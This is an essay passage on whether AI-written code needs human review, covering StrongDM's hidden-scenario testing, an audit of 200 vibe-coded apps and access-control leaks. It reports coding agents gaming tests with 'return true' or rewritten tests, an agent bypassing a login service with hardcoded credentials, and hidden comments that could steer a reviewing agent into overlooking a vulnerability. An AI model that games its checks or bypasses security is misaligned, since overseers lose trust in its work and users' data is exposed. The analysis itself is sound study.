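Both views so far hold that the check that matters is a person reading the code, but they differ over when it can be skipped. Some experienced engineers now think it nearly always can be. They don't read generated code, even in products their companies sell, and use tests, other programs and other models to check it. If that works for them, perhaps the physiotherapist needs better automated checks rather than a programmer.

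### The case against human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, made the broadest case for this view. Teams review code to find faults, keep to a common style, spread knowledge and stay aware of how a program is changing. Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argued that coding agents can do all of this more cheaply than people. A human reviewer usually reads only the changed lines, while an agent can also read the surrounding files, the tests and the code's history, then write a fix, rerun the tests and explain the change to the team. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and often wait more than a day for a response to their own changes.

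In many companies agents now write code and people must approve it. Monperrus calls this arrangement a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines that contain a subtle mistake. The reviewer sees tidy code and passing tests, and approves the change without real scrutiny, which would take too long. Agents also write code faster than people can read it, so unreviewed changes pile up, and the pressure to clear them makes each review more superficial.

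Monperrus would have people handle high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. These exceptions cover much of the booking app, because the code that controls who can read the treatment notes is high-risk and the physiotherapist never told the agent most of what the practice requires.

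*The End of Code Review* is a position paper with no new experiment, and its evidence is too weak to support its title. Much of that evidence concerns how often agents can repair faults that somebody has already reported, which is a different skill from noticing unreported faults. Monperrus also cites research at Microsoft which found that human reviewers rarely catch deep logic errors. This supports the claim that teams would lose little by dropping human review, but it also means that matching a human reviewer is a low standard for agents. Only measurements of the agents' performance can show whether they exceed it.

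Monperrus concedes that a person who is unsure about a change will typically admit it, while a model may approve the change anyway. Someone could also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, for instance by writing in a comment that it should overlook a vulnerability. Researchers have no complete defence against this. The risk applies to an app like the physiotherapist's, which may use packages written by strangers.

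### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can get into which of a company's systems, so a fault in it could let an intruder in. In July 2025 three people there set up a team under the rule that nobody would write code by hand. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, described the result in February. McCarthy, a co-founder of the company and one of the three, gives a second rule as well: "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The method, which the team calls a software factory, works roughly like this:

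1. People write a specification of what the software must do.
2. They also assemble scenarios, each of which tells how a user tries to get something done from start to finish. They often store these outside the codebase, where the coding agents cannot see them.
3. Agents write the software from the specification.
4. Simulated users act out the scenarios, with the software connected to copies of outside services instead of the real ones.
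5. A model judges whether each attempt would have satisfied the user, and the agents go on revising the code without any human review.

The team developed the hidden scenarios after an early failure. Its first agents made little progress until the team gave them tests to pass, and then the agents took shortcuts. One was to write "return true", which makes a piece of code return yes whatever the input. Suppose part of the booking app has to decide whether a user may open a treatment note, and the only test checks that the physiotherapist can open one. Code that always returns yes passes this test but lets everyone else open the note too. An agent that can edit the tests has an even easier shortcut, because it can rewrite a test to match whatever the code does.

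McCarthy compares the scenarios to a holdout set, the data that developers keep out of a machine-learning model's training so they can test the model on unfamiliar cases. An agent that can't see or reach the scenarios can't tailor its code to them or rewrite them. Code that simply returned "true" would fail when a simulated stranger asked for a note. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, likened this to hiring an outside team to attack the software, which is expensive but highly effective. But the scenarios have to stay hidden. If the agents get a detailed report of every failure, they gradually learn about the scenarios and can start fitting the code to them.

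The copies of outside services make testing on this scale possible. StrongDM's product works with services such as Slack, a workplace chat program, and Okta, which manages logins. Those services limit how many requests a customer can send, and testing a dangerous failure on a live system could do real harm. So the team had agents build copies of six services from their public documentation. To keep the copies accurate, the team required them to work with the popular software libraries that programmers use to connect to the real services. The team could then run thousands of scenarios an hour. For the booking app, a copy of the text-message service would let simulated patients make ten thousand appointments, or show what happens when the service fails halfway through sending the reminders, without texting any real patients.

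StrongDM's own software includes language models, which may respond differently to the same request, so the team replaced a simple pass or fail with a score it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs observed

Suppose simulated users act out 50 scenarios on the booking app, 20 times each, and the judge passes 980 of the 1,000 runs, giving a satisfaction score of 98%. If the 20 failures are scattered across scenarios, the app is slightly unreliable. If they are all runs of the one scenario in which a stranger asks for a patient's notes, the app gives the notes away every time, yet the score is the same. So anyone who uses such a score also needs to look at which runs failed and how much each failure matters.

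### After February

Willison visited the team in October 2025, three months after it began, and saw working demonstrations of the copied services and simulated users. That is good evidence that three people can build such a system quickly. The public accounts don't include a count of the faults that reached customers, so readers can't tell from them how reliable the products are.

The team's later reports don't supply one either. StrongDM's *Weather Report* (2026), a running list of the models the team uses, has entries up to 12 March. In February the team was using an OpenAI model to write code and Anthropic's Opus to criticise it. In March it adopted a newer OpenAI model for planning and for criticising the overall structure of programs. Delinea, another security firm, completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents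 with Continuous Identity Authorization*). Delinea has since joined with Yubico, which makes security keys, to offer software factories a "human-gated deployment" in which a verified person authorises critical steps. This suggests that customers want a named person to make the decision, though it is consistent with the team's rule, since a person can approve a release without reading any of it.

Other companies have taken up parts of the method. *Trying the Software factory pattern* (2026) describes how Imprint moved all its engineers to coding agents in January and by September was working out how to adopt a factory of its own. Copies of outside services are also becoming available to buy. In *LocalStack Acquires WonderTwin AI to Gain SaaS App Emulation Platform*, Vizard (2026) reported in September on the sale of a firm that makes them.

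One factory is known to have failed. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani (2026) recounts how Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, ran a fully automated factory for about four months while nobody looked at the code. It ended in a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to trace. Osmani thinks models handle small, immediate changes well but let the structure of a large program decay, and that tests can keep passing as this happens. Like StrongDM's success, this is one team's story, and the agents have improved since. Still, it shows that months of passing tests are weak evidence that anyone, human or machine, will be able to repair the program later.

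### Engineers who stopped reading

Robert C. Martin has been writing software for about 60 years and wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on making code easy to read. On 23 July 2026 he said on X that he no longer read any of the code his AI agents wrote, because that was the only way to benefit from their speed (quoted in Seemann, 2026, *Releasing AI-generated software*). Instead, he surrounds the agents with "extreme constraints" and says he has very high confidence in code that satisfies them.

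Some of the constraints are ordinary tests of small pieces of code. Others are Gherkin tests, which describe in structured plain language what the software should do in a given situation. Martin also uses mutation testing, which checks the tests themselves. A program makes small deliberate errors in the code, such as changing "later than" to "earlier than", and then runs the tests. If the tests still pass, they would also miss a real error of that kind. Mutation testing would expose weak tests for the booking app. It can't reveal that the app lacks a login check nobody asked for, because there is no code to alter.

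Other programmers soon asked who checks the constraints. Huxiu's *开发者是否应阅读AI生成代码* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange, reports that Martin has agents write the checking tools too and doesn't read those either, but surrounds them with tests. Martin does the final checks himself, reviewing the Gherkin tests and quality-control procedures, in full or by sampling depending on how critical the job is, and regularly trying out the finished software by hand. He also strictly limits how long and complicated any piece of code can be, because he has seen agents get stuck in messy code they wrote and has had to untangle it for them.

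In August Martin posted about a cycle in which agents diagnose problems, fix them, audit the fixes and repair whatever the audit finds. *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) collects these posts. Martin advised people to read an agent's audit of its own work very carefully, especially the part about what it had not done. He found the work hard and said it drew on all his engineering skill "even though I barely look at the code".

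By September Martin had given up much of this apparatus, but he did not go back to reading code. In a post quoted in *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026), he wrote that the agents had improved so much while he was getting his constraints to work that "the need for my harness was obviated". This could mean that the agents now make so few mistakes that lighter checks are enough, or it could be the normalization of deviance that worries Willison. Fowler found Martin's posts frustratingly short of detail, and without a record of the faults the constraints were still catching when Martin relaxed them, nobody else can tell which explanation is right.

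Seemann, a programmer who writes about how developers know that their software works, had been sceptical of agents testing agents. His first reaction to Martin's post was to ask how anyone could know that unread code is correct. He then conceded that even careful code review misses some bugs, although some research ranks it among the better ways to find them. Programmers who write their tests before the code also make mistakes, most often by not thinking of a test they need. Seemann compares automated development to self-driving cars, which need to be better than human drivers but not perfect. He says there seems to be "no inherent barrier" to automated development becoming better than human development, but he doesn't claim that it already is.

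This is a problem for Kemper's claim that secure software requires manual review. If manual review also misses faults, its defenders need to show that it misses fewer than machines do, or at least different ones. Machine checking has to meet the same standard, so defenders of manual review can fairly ask for data on the faults that machines miss.

### When the builder and the judge share blind spots

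*Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a Stanford Law School commentary on StrongDM's factory, objects that it looks circular to have one model write the code and another decide whether it works. A human tester is useful because they bring different assumptions and make different mistakes from the programmer. When one kind of model does both jobs, much of that difference disappears. Agents that work towards a score will also find ways to raise it that don't help the user. The team noticed the crude case of "return true", but subtler ones will be harder to catch.

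A hypothetical example shows how much depends on whether judges miss the same faults. Suppose 10% of the apps an agent builds have a serious fault, and a judge misses the fault in one in five of those apps. Then 2% of all the apps get through with an unnoticed fault. A second judge with the same miss rate, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's, cuts this to 0.4%. But if a quarter of the serious faults are of a kind that no current model notices, at least 2.5% of apps get through with one, however many models judge them.

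Monperrus accepts that a model may fail to flag the kind of vulnerability it tends to produce, and recommends using several reviewers built on different models, including specialised ones for security. StrongDM similarly pairs models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But models from rival companies were probably trained on much of the same public code, so using both doesn't guarantee independent reviews.

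Running the software is a better reply, because the result doesn't depend on a model's opinion. If a script requests a patient's notes from the booking app without logging in, the app either returns them or rejects the request. Bouchery (2026), in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, describes a routine in which the agent writes plain-language test cases from the specification before it writes any code, covering as many unusual situations as it can find. The agent later turns these cases into a script that tests the running application without using a model. A model therefore can't invent the result, though Bouchery adds that the result is only as good as the test. StrongDM's method loses some of this advantage when a model scores the runs.

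Keeping the tests away from the coding agents deals with cheating. In an article summarised in Fowler's *Recent Changes* (2026), Matteo Vaccari makes a related proposal to put the customer's tests into data files that people can read and that are easier to protect from agents' changes. But a hidden test catches only what somebody thought to test. If neither the specification nor any scenario mentions a stranger trying to read the notes, the notes can be open to anyone even when the agents don't cheat and every run satisfies its user. The replies are therefore much stronger against the objection that agents will game their tests than against the objection that builder and judge may both overlook the same thing. To catch such an omission, someone or something other than the builder and judge has to supply the missing case.

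### Who supplies the missing case

In all these accounts the outsider is an expert. Kindel (2026), in *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief*, reports building or upgrading five products in 120 days without seeing a line of code. Kindel started programming in 1981 and led the teams behind Windows Home Server and parts of Amazon's Alexa. Kindel refines a specification, has agents build and test the product, then deletes everything except the specification and the tests and has agents build it again properly. Kindel studies the specification hardest, then the automated checks, then the product's behaviour, and reads test plans with more suspicion than code. Kindel looks at the code only when something seems wrong, for example when it "smells expensive or insecure", which takes expertise to recognise.

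Kindel compares this to compilers, whose output programmers stopped inspecting long ago. A reader of the post objected that a compiler reliably translates the same code in the same way, under a published definition of the language, while a model given the same request twice may write two different programs. The inputs also differ. Source code specifies exactly what the computer should do, whereas a request for online patient booking leaves most of that open, and the expert's specification has to fill the gaps. StrongDM released one of its tools only as a specification, in three documents that Willison describes as covering the software in "meticulous detail".

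The physiotherapist could write some excellent scenarios, such as a parent booking for two children from one phone number, or a patient who needs 45 minutes picking a half-hour slot. But the physiotherapist is unlikely to think of a patient who logs in properly, changes a number in the web address and gets somebody else's notes. Martin, Kindel and StrongDM's team have spent careers learning about cases like that. Their success shows that experts can stop reading code, but not that people who could never read it can get the same results.

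Cost is another obstacle. McCarthy suggested that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on running models had room for improvement. Willison put this at about $20,000 a month and said the method was far less interesting at that price. A small booking app would need only a tiny fraction of that testing, but it also saves the practice very little.

Agents might supply the expertise too. A current model, asked to list ways someone could misuse a booking app, would very likely include the changed web address. The company that runs the app-building platform could also try a standard set of attacks on every app before publishing it. The physiotherapist would then be relying on the platform's engineers to have chosen the right attacks, and Hardwig's chain of trust would end with somebody who knows the subject. This arrangement fits Osmani's rule that work can run without human reading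 if the check on it takes little effort, runs often and is hard to fake. Under the same rule, people should keep reading parts such as the login system, where a wrong answer would have serious consequences and only a person would catch it. A platform could already automate the check on appointment lengths, but before automating the check on who can see the notes, it would have to show that its attacks find the faults a specialist would find.

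## How often vibe-coded software has faults its users cannot see

An owner who cannot read code could still judge an app by the record of similar apps, if someone competent has inspected enough of them. The fullest record so far is *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, by Junquan Deng, Zhiyu Fan and Ruijie Meng. They looked for vulnerabilities in 200 vibe-coded apps that were live on the internet and found at least one in 182 of them (91%).

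### An audit of 200 live apps

Nobody labels an app as vibe-coded, so the researchers searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in a project. They found 74,800 projects, and 38,078 remained after they removed those that were tiny, enormous, barely documented or not really applications. They then kept a project only if an AI system had made the first recorded change, at least 90% of all the changes and at least 90% of the lines. That left 9,041 applications, including 984 live web apps, and the researchers drew their 200 from these at random.

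The researchers had two coding agents audit each app, each with two sets of security instructions, which produced 11,150 reports. They merged reports of the same fault and dropped faults that a person had introduced, leaving 2,125 candidates. Another agent checked whether an attacker could reach each fault and tried a harmless attack on the live app, which cut the list to 1,287. Two of the researchers then separately examined each remaining candidate and kept the 1,186 that both judged exploitable. The last two steps removed about 44% of the distinct candidates, so a count of what the AI auditors first reported would have been much too high.

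The final list seems fairly complete. Two outside security specialists audited 20 of the projects without seeing the list and found nothing new. The method also found 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities in a practice application.

The typical affected app had six vulnerabilities, and the researchers rated 65.77% of all the vulnerabilities Critical or High, the top two of their four grades. The 91% includes any app with a single minor fault, so a more useful figure for the booking app is the 64% of apps that had broken access control, which let someone see or do things the app should have reserved for others. Nearly four in five of these access faults were Critical or High, and about as many were in the back end, the part of an app that runs out of its users' sight. One of the live apps, which belonged to a healthcare provider, had a fault that exposed a large amount of customer information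 and another that let an attacker take full control of its back end.

Smaller apps had fewer vulnerabilities in total but more per line of code. Apps with up to 5,000 lines averaged about two vulnerabilities each, compared with twelve for apps with over 20,000 lines. The physiotherapist's app is probably in the smaller group, but that group included only 15 of the 200 apps.

### How the faults got in

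The researchers traced each vulnerability to the change that introduced it. They blamed 63% on what they call knowledge defects, in which the agent or the user failed to recognise a security requirement. Most of these broke rules that nobody had stated because an engineer would follow them without being asked, such as scrambling passwords before storing them. Sometimes the agent left a step to a user who had never heard of it. One agent saved copies of a database in the project's folder and left the user to keep them private. The user published the whole folder, including people's names and email addresses.

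Another 23% were objective defects, in which getting the app to work took priority over keeping it secure. In one project, the login service kept returning an error, so the agent bypassed it by adding a second way to log in, with a username and password written into the code.

The remaining 13.5% were memory defects, in which the agent lost track of a security task or failed to apply a protection everywhere. One app's login code contained a note to add the password check later. Nobody added it, so anyone could log in with a registered email address. If the booking app had this fault, the physiotherapist would log in with the right password every morning and never learn that a wrong one also worked.

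### No human-written apps to compare

The study can't show that vibe coding makes software less secure, because the researchers didn't audit a matched group of hand-written apps. They include industry figures showing broken access control in 3.74% of applications, but warn against comparing these directly with their own results because the methods and range of software were different. Small firms' hand-written apps might do nearly as badly under the same audit. This matters if the physiotherapist is choosing between vibe coding and hiring a programmer, but it matters less to patients whose notes are already in the app.

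The sample also differs from the booking app in ways that could make its fault rate too high or too low an estimate for the app. The researchers could tell that AI had written the code but not whether anyone had read it. Some of the 200 may therefore be the work of careful engineers, and the rate for strict vibe coding could be higher. All the code was public, which makes faults easier to find than in an app whose back end outsiders cannot inspect. The apps were also built with models older than today's.

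### Better models and better requests

To see what might prevent such faults, the researchers restored each project to its state before the fault appeared, for 70 of the vulnerabilities. They then asked an agent to build the same feature again, three times in each of eight set-ups, for a total of 1,680 runs. The baseline was a short, non-expert request to GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models.

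| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the vulnerability came back |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Added security instructions for the agent | 11.9% |
| Request for code that is ready for production | 11.0% |
| Request for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request that the agent review its changes | 23.8% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |

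The stronger model did no better than the middle one. Adding a few words about production to the request, which anyone could do, more than halved the rate of the fault. The detailed technical request did worst, apparently because the agent followed it literally and used less judgement of its own. A friend who helps the physiotherapist by writing a detailed technical specification could therefore make the app less safe. In about a fifth of the runs where the fault recurred, the agent had identified the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning in a code comment.

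These rates understate the agents' mistakes in one respect, since the researchers counted only the return of the original fault and not any new ones. Even at 11%, the risk accumulates over a whole app. If building the booking app gives an agent six separate chances to make a mistake like these, the probability that it avoids all six is 0.743⁶, or about 17%, at the 25.7% rate. At the 11% rate, it is about 50%.

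*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested a longer request on complete apps. Claude Code and Codex each built 100 apps from specifications, once with a paragraph of security requirements and once without. One requirement was that users should reach only their own records. With the paragraph, automated scanners reported about a third fewer problems per app, and reports of serious problems in the app's own code fell by nearly half. But the apps relied on roughly twice as many outside packages, so the scanners gave a greater number of serious warnings about known faults in those packages.

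Andročec did not confirm that anyone could exploit the reported problems, and scanners also miss many real problems. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites an older test on code from GitHub's Copilot in which a scanner found the weakness in 18% of the samples, while people found it in 74%.

### A missing rule in the database

One kind of access fault shows how an app can look perfect to its owner while it exposes every patient. Many vibe-coded apps keep their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. A visitor's browser sends requests straight to the database, along with a key that anyone can find in the page's code. The key is meant to be public. What protects the data is row-level security, a set of rules inside the database that determine which rows each person may read or change. Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains that such a rule works like a condition added to every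 request. Suppose a patient's browser asks for:

every row in the notes table

With the right rule in place, the database treats this as:

every row in the notes table that belongs to the person logged in

Supabase's *RLS Disabled in Public* warns that if row-level security is off, anyone with the project's web address can read, change and delete the rows in the database.

Suppose the booking app has no such rule. When patient 217 logs in, the page requests patient 217's notes from the database and displays them. The physiotherapist tests this with two invented patients, and each sees only their own notes. The screens would look the same if the rule existed, because the page only requests the notes of the patient who is logged in. But the request comes from the patient's browser, and a stranger can copy it, delete the part that limits it to patient 217, send it, and receive the notes of all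 400 patients.

Trying out the app can make this worse. If the agent switches on row-level security but writes no rules, the database returns nothing and the notes disappear from the screen. The physiotherapist complains, and the agent can bring the notes back by writing either the correct rule or one that gives everyone access. Both repairs look the same to the physiotherapist, because ordinary use doesn't show when a rule is too loose.

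Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found this fault in March 2025 on a site built with Lovable. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how changing one request returned the email addresses of about 500 people. Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script that tried the same thing on the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. It found tables with inadequate rules in 170 of them (10.3%). The exposed data included names, phone numbers and payment details. The script didn't check pages that required a login, so the true share may have been higher, although some of the tables may have held nothing private.

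In April Lovable added a security scanner, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a table had an access rule, so a rule that let everybody in would have passed. In May Palmer retested the first site, bypassed all the access rules by removing the login details from a request, and added a record marked as paid without paying. The fault then entered the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-48757. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) lists it as disputed, because Lovable holds that its customers accept responsibility for protecting their apps' data.

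Supabase has since changed its defaults so that browsers cannot reach a new table until someone grants access. It announced the change in April, explaining that agents now create tables without human review (Supabase, 2026). The change applies to new projects from 30 May and to new tables in existing projects from 30 October. Tables that already existed keep their old access, so the change does not protect the notes in an older booking app. In a newer app, a page that needs a blocked table gets an error message containing the command to grant access, and an agent can run that command without adding the row-level rule.

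### Apps that exposed their users

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, drew wide attention in January 2026. Its founder said that AI had written all of its code. Researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found that its database had no rules limiting which rows each user could access. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that they could read and change everything in the database, including private messages, tens of thousands of email addresses, and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords for the agents' accounts.

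Moltbook's team needed four rounds of repairs that night. The first two protected several database tables, but strangers could still edit anyone's posts. After the team fixed that, Wiz found another open table with more than 29,000 email addresses. An owner who closes the one reported gap may easily leave others open. Wiz's researcher told Fortune (2026) that Wiz had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded apps.

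The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes an education app that Lovable hosted and featured on its own site, where it had more than 100,000 views. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities in it. The worst was a reversed login check that gave strangers full access and blocked people who had logged in. This fault had evidently gone unfixed despite the app's large audience, and it exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts.

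The same article describes a fault in Lovable's own platform that let anyone with a free account obtain other people's source code, including any database passwords in it. A researcher reported this on 3 March. Lovable fixed it for new projects, but older ones were still exposed 48 days later. The company first called the exposure intended behaviour and then partly apologised. A fault like this could expose the physiotherapist's patients' data even if the booking app's own code were flawless.

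Researchers found these cases by searching for them, so the cases are weak evidence of how often criminals do the same. In the invented example of the booking app, the benefits outweighed the harm only if the chance of a leak stayed below 2% a year. Suppose that the app has a 64% chance of an access fault, as in the audit, and that any such fault exposes the notes. The chance that someone finds and uses the fault in a given year must then be below 0.02 / 0.64, or about 3%. Nobody knows whether it is, but Palmer's script checked 1,645 sites within about a day, so a small practice can't count on being too obscure to attract attention.

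### What newer models do

Security benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, cover more recent models than the audit does. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) has 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. In each task, an agent had to replace the code that had contained a vulnerability, using a description of what the code should do that didn't mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the agent's code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. The six agents tested produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and withstood the attack in only 25.1%.

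The agents did best on memory errors, which careful programming tends to prevent, producing working, secure code in 34% of those attempts. They did worst where security depended on an unstated policy, succeeding in 18% of attempts at access control and under 1% at tasks that involved withholding private information. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised the overall success rate by 16 to 22 percentage points for three of the four models that Wu and colleagues retested, but it hardly helped with private information.

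These tasks are much harder than ordinary work. Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases, and every task comes from code in which the original developers had left a vulnerability. A score of 25% therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of the code such models write is insecure, or that the models do worse than people.

Other tests give very different figures. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code with the Sonnet 5.5 model wrote working, secure code in 86.7% of attempts at 48 tasks. Asking it to write secure code raised this only to 87.9%, because more of the code then failed to work. Veracode, which sells code-security services, reports in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* that more than 100 models have averaged 56% on its security tests over four years, with no improvement. The best model in its latest round, GPT-5.5, scored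 68%. These results probably differ more because of the choice of tasks than because of the models, and none of them gives a fault rate for a booking app.

The problem of unstated requirements appears in several studies, and developers may be able to reduce it. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that agents that wrote insecure code were less likely to plan and test for unstated requirements, and that training aimed at this weakness improved the results.

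A newer model may also write less secure code when it extends an old app than when it builds a new one. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on programs written in C and C++. Every agent wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. Three slightly older agents did the same on the back ends of web apps. If the booking app's first version lacks proper access checks, a waiting list that a better model adds later may well lack them too.

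### Wrong results

There is far less evidence on how often vibe-coded software gives wrong results. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classifies 86,726 programs that would not compile or that failed while running, written by older and mostly smaller models. It leaves out programs that ran but gave a wrong answer, because recognising those requires knowing what the program was supposed to do.

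Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, checked by hand for failures in apps that seemed to work. They had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build four small web apps and then change them in three further steps, and compared the results with expectations they had written down beforehand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every kind of app. All three systems built image galleries that saved a favourite picture by its position in the list, so a reload could change which pictures were marked as favourites. A booking app that stored treatment notes in this way could attach them to the wrong patients.

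Another of the apps scheduled workshop speakers under a rule that no speaker could have more than one slot. When later asked to let several speakers share a slot, all three systems made the change but also dropped the original rule, which nobody had asked them to do. Something similar could happen when the physiotherapist takes on a colleague and asks for two patients to be able to book the same half-hour. The app might then let both patients book the same physiotherapist.

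Four apps from each of three systems are too few to estimate a failure rate. Unlike an open database, a lost scheduling rule is a fault the physiotherapist could find without technical knowledge, by trying to make a booking the app should refuse.

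## What a person who cannot read code can find out by testing

The physiotherapist knows that one person can't treat two patients at once, so they can recognise a booking that the app should have refused. Every test needs some way to tell what the right result should be, which software researchers call a "test oracle". Barr, Harman and colleagues explain in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without an automatic oracle, a person has to decide whether each result is correct. This is true even if a computer can make ten thousand trial bookings overnight.

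The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker argued in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982) that for some programs there is no practical way to check whether the output is correct. People often write a program because they don't know the answer and can't easily work it out.

The physiotherapist can, however, judge whether most of the booking app works correctly. She or he knows which appointments clash, how long a first visit takes and whose injury a note describes, and can judge these points better than a professional tester, who would have to ask. Similarly, the school-trips app listed every pupil enrolled on a trip as owing money, an error that a teacher who had collected the money would soon notice.

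Privacy is harder to test. The physiotherapist knows that a stranger should get nothing from the app, but can't see what a stranger would actually get. For some requirements, such as how the app should store passwords, the physiotherapist can't see what the app does and doesn't know what it should do.

Software tools are a poor substitute for the knowledge a tester lacks. Google's tool supplied a summary of the finished school-trips app that listed the birth-year limit and the minimum age under "strict validation rules", but Mancas and Mancas broke both rules by typing in a date. If a model writes the tests, someone still has to judge them. In Kaufman (2026), *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, 86 programmers judged generated assertions, the lines of a test that state what should be true. They judged the correct ones accurately 74% of the time and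 the incorrect ones only 49% of the time.

The physiotherapist could also have a second model build the same app and compare the two. If they give different answers, at least one is wrong, so the comparison can find faults even when nobody knows the right answer. But both may make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program, written separately by people, on a million inputs. The blog Shape of Code calculates that two or more versions would have failed together on about 127 inputs if their mistakes had been unrelated, but they did so on 1,255. For a set of model-generated programs in the language Rust, the blog gives 6 expected shared failures and 424 actual ones.

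### How well people judge results

A person can know enough to judge a result and still misjudge it. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of a company's sales data. A model had written and run the code, and the participants read a plain-language account of its methods and results. Virk and Liu warned them in every task that the AI often made mistakes, and had them restate the method in their own words. They paid participants $8 and offered the three best performers a further $6.

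The participants caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some that could have led to bad decisions. In one task the model was supposed to try prices between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000, and five of the ten noticed. Most did not object when an analysis of sales peaks ignored holidays, although they worked in marketing. They were better at criticising what was on the page than at noticing what was missing. In a second survey, eight of nine people caught the single-price mistake when Virk and Liu broke the account into clear steps, but only four of nine did when each step also included alternative methods.

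The samples are tiny, the model is old, and the participants were judging statistical methods they didn't use themselves. A booking page is easier to judge. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) notes that users can readily evaluate an app's visible behaviour even when they could not easily have built the app. In the study, 100 students built small web apps through a chat window, without seeing any code. The quality of the finished apps correlated with achievement in computer science at 0.39 and with writing skill at 0.29. The first correlation accounts for about 15% of the variation in quality, so training helps even when the code is hidden, but most of the difference between people comes from something else. The students also had sample applications to check their own against, which the physiotherapist lacks.

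Researchers have studied spreadsheets much more extensively, and many people who build them have no training in software. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) summarises nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people inspected spreadsheets and found 60% of the errors on average. In one study, experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Each of the three hardest was found by fewer than 10% of them, and nobody found all 14. In other research, experienced inspectors worked faster but did not find more errors. Omissions are especially hard to spot, as they were for the marketing professionals.

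People checking software also tend to err in its favour. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes earlier studies in which spreadsheet users were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to reject a right one. Just seeing the spreadsheet produce values made them more confident in it. The physiotherapist has watched the app take bookings for weeks and may trust it more for the same reason.

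A second tester helps. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that software inspectors find 40% to 60% of errors when they work alone and 70% to 80% when they work in groups. Three people who each found half the errors independently would find 87.5% between them, so inspectors evidently tend to miss some of the same errors. Even so, a receptionist who tests the app separately would probably find faults that the physiotherapist missed.

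More warnings would probably do less good. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers were about as likely as professionals to agree that generated code can look correct but have deeper problems. But non-developers were more likely to say they gave up fixing faults because they couldn't understand the code.

### What 60 clean bookings show

Suppose the physiotherapist makes 60 varied trial bookings and every one comes out right. If p is the chance that any one booking goes wrong, the chance that n bookings in a row go right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run of 60 would happen about 0.2% of the time if p were 10%, and 55% of the time if p were 1%. The clean run is therefore good evidence against a failure rate of 10%, but hardly any evidence against one of 1%.

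By convention, statisticians often draw the line at the failure rate that would produce a clean run only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 bookings this gives 4.9%, called the 95% upper limit. If the app spoiled about five bookings in every 100, the physiotherapist would still have a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no failures in the trial.

For more than about 30 trials, 3/n is a good approximation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen.

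| Clean trials in a row | Failure rate still possible (95% upper limit) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 bookings fail, the physiotherapist would need about 30,000 bookings in a row without a failure. At 15 appointments a day and 250 working days a year, that would take eight years of real use.

The 4.9% figure is an upper limit, so the app's failure rate may be far lower, or even zero. If the true rate were 5%, three of every 60 bookings would fail on average, and more than three would fail about 35% of the time. The rule of three therefore does not mean that at most three of the next 60 bookings will fail, a misreading that *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) corrects.

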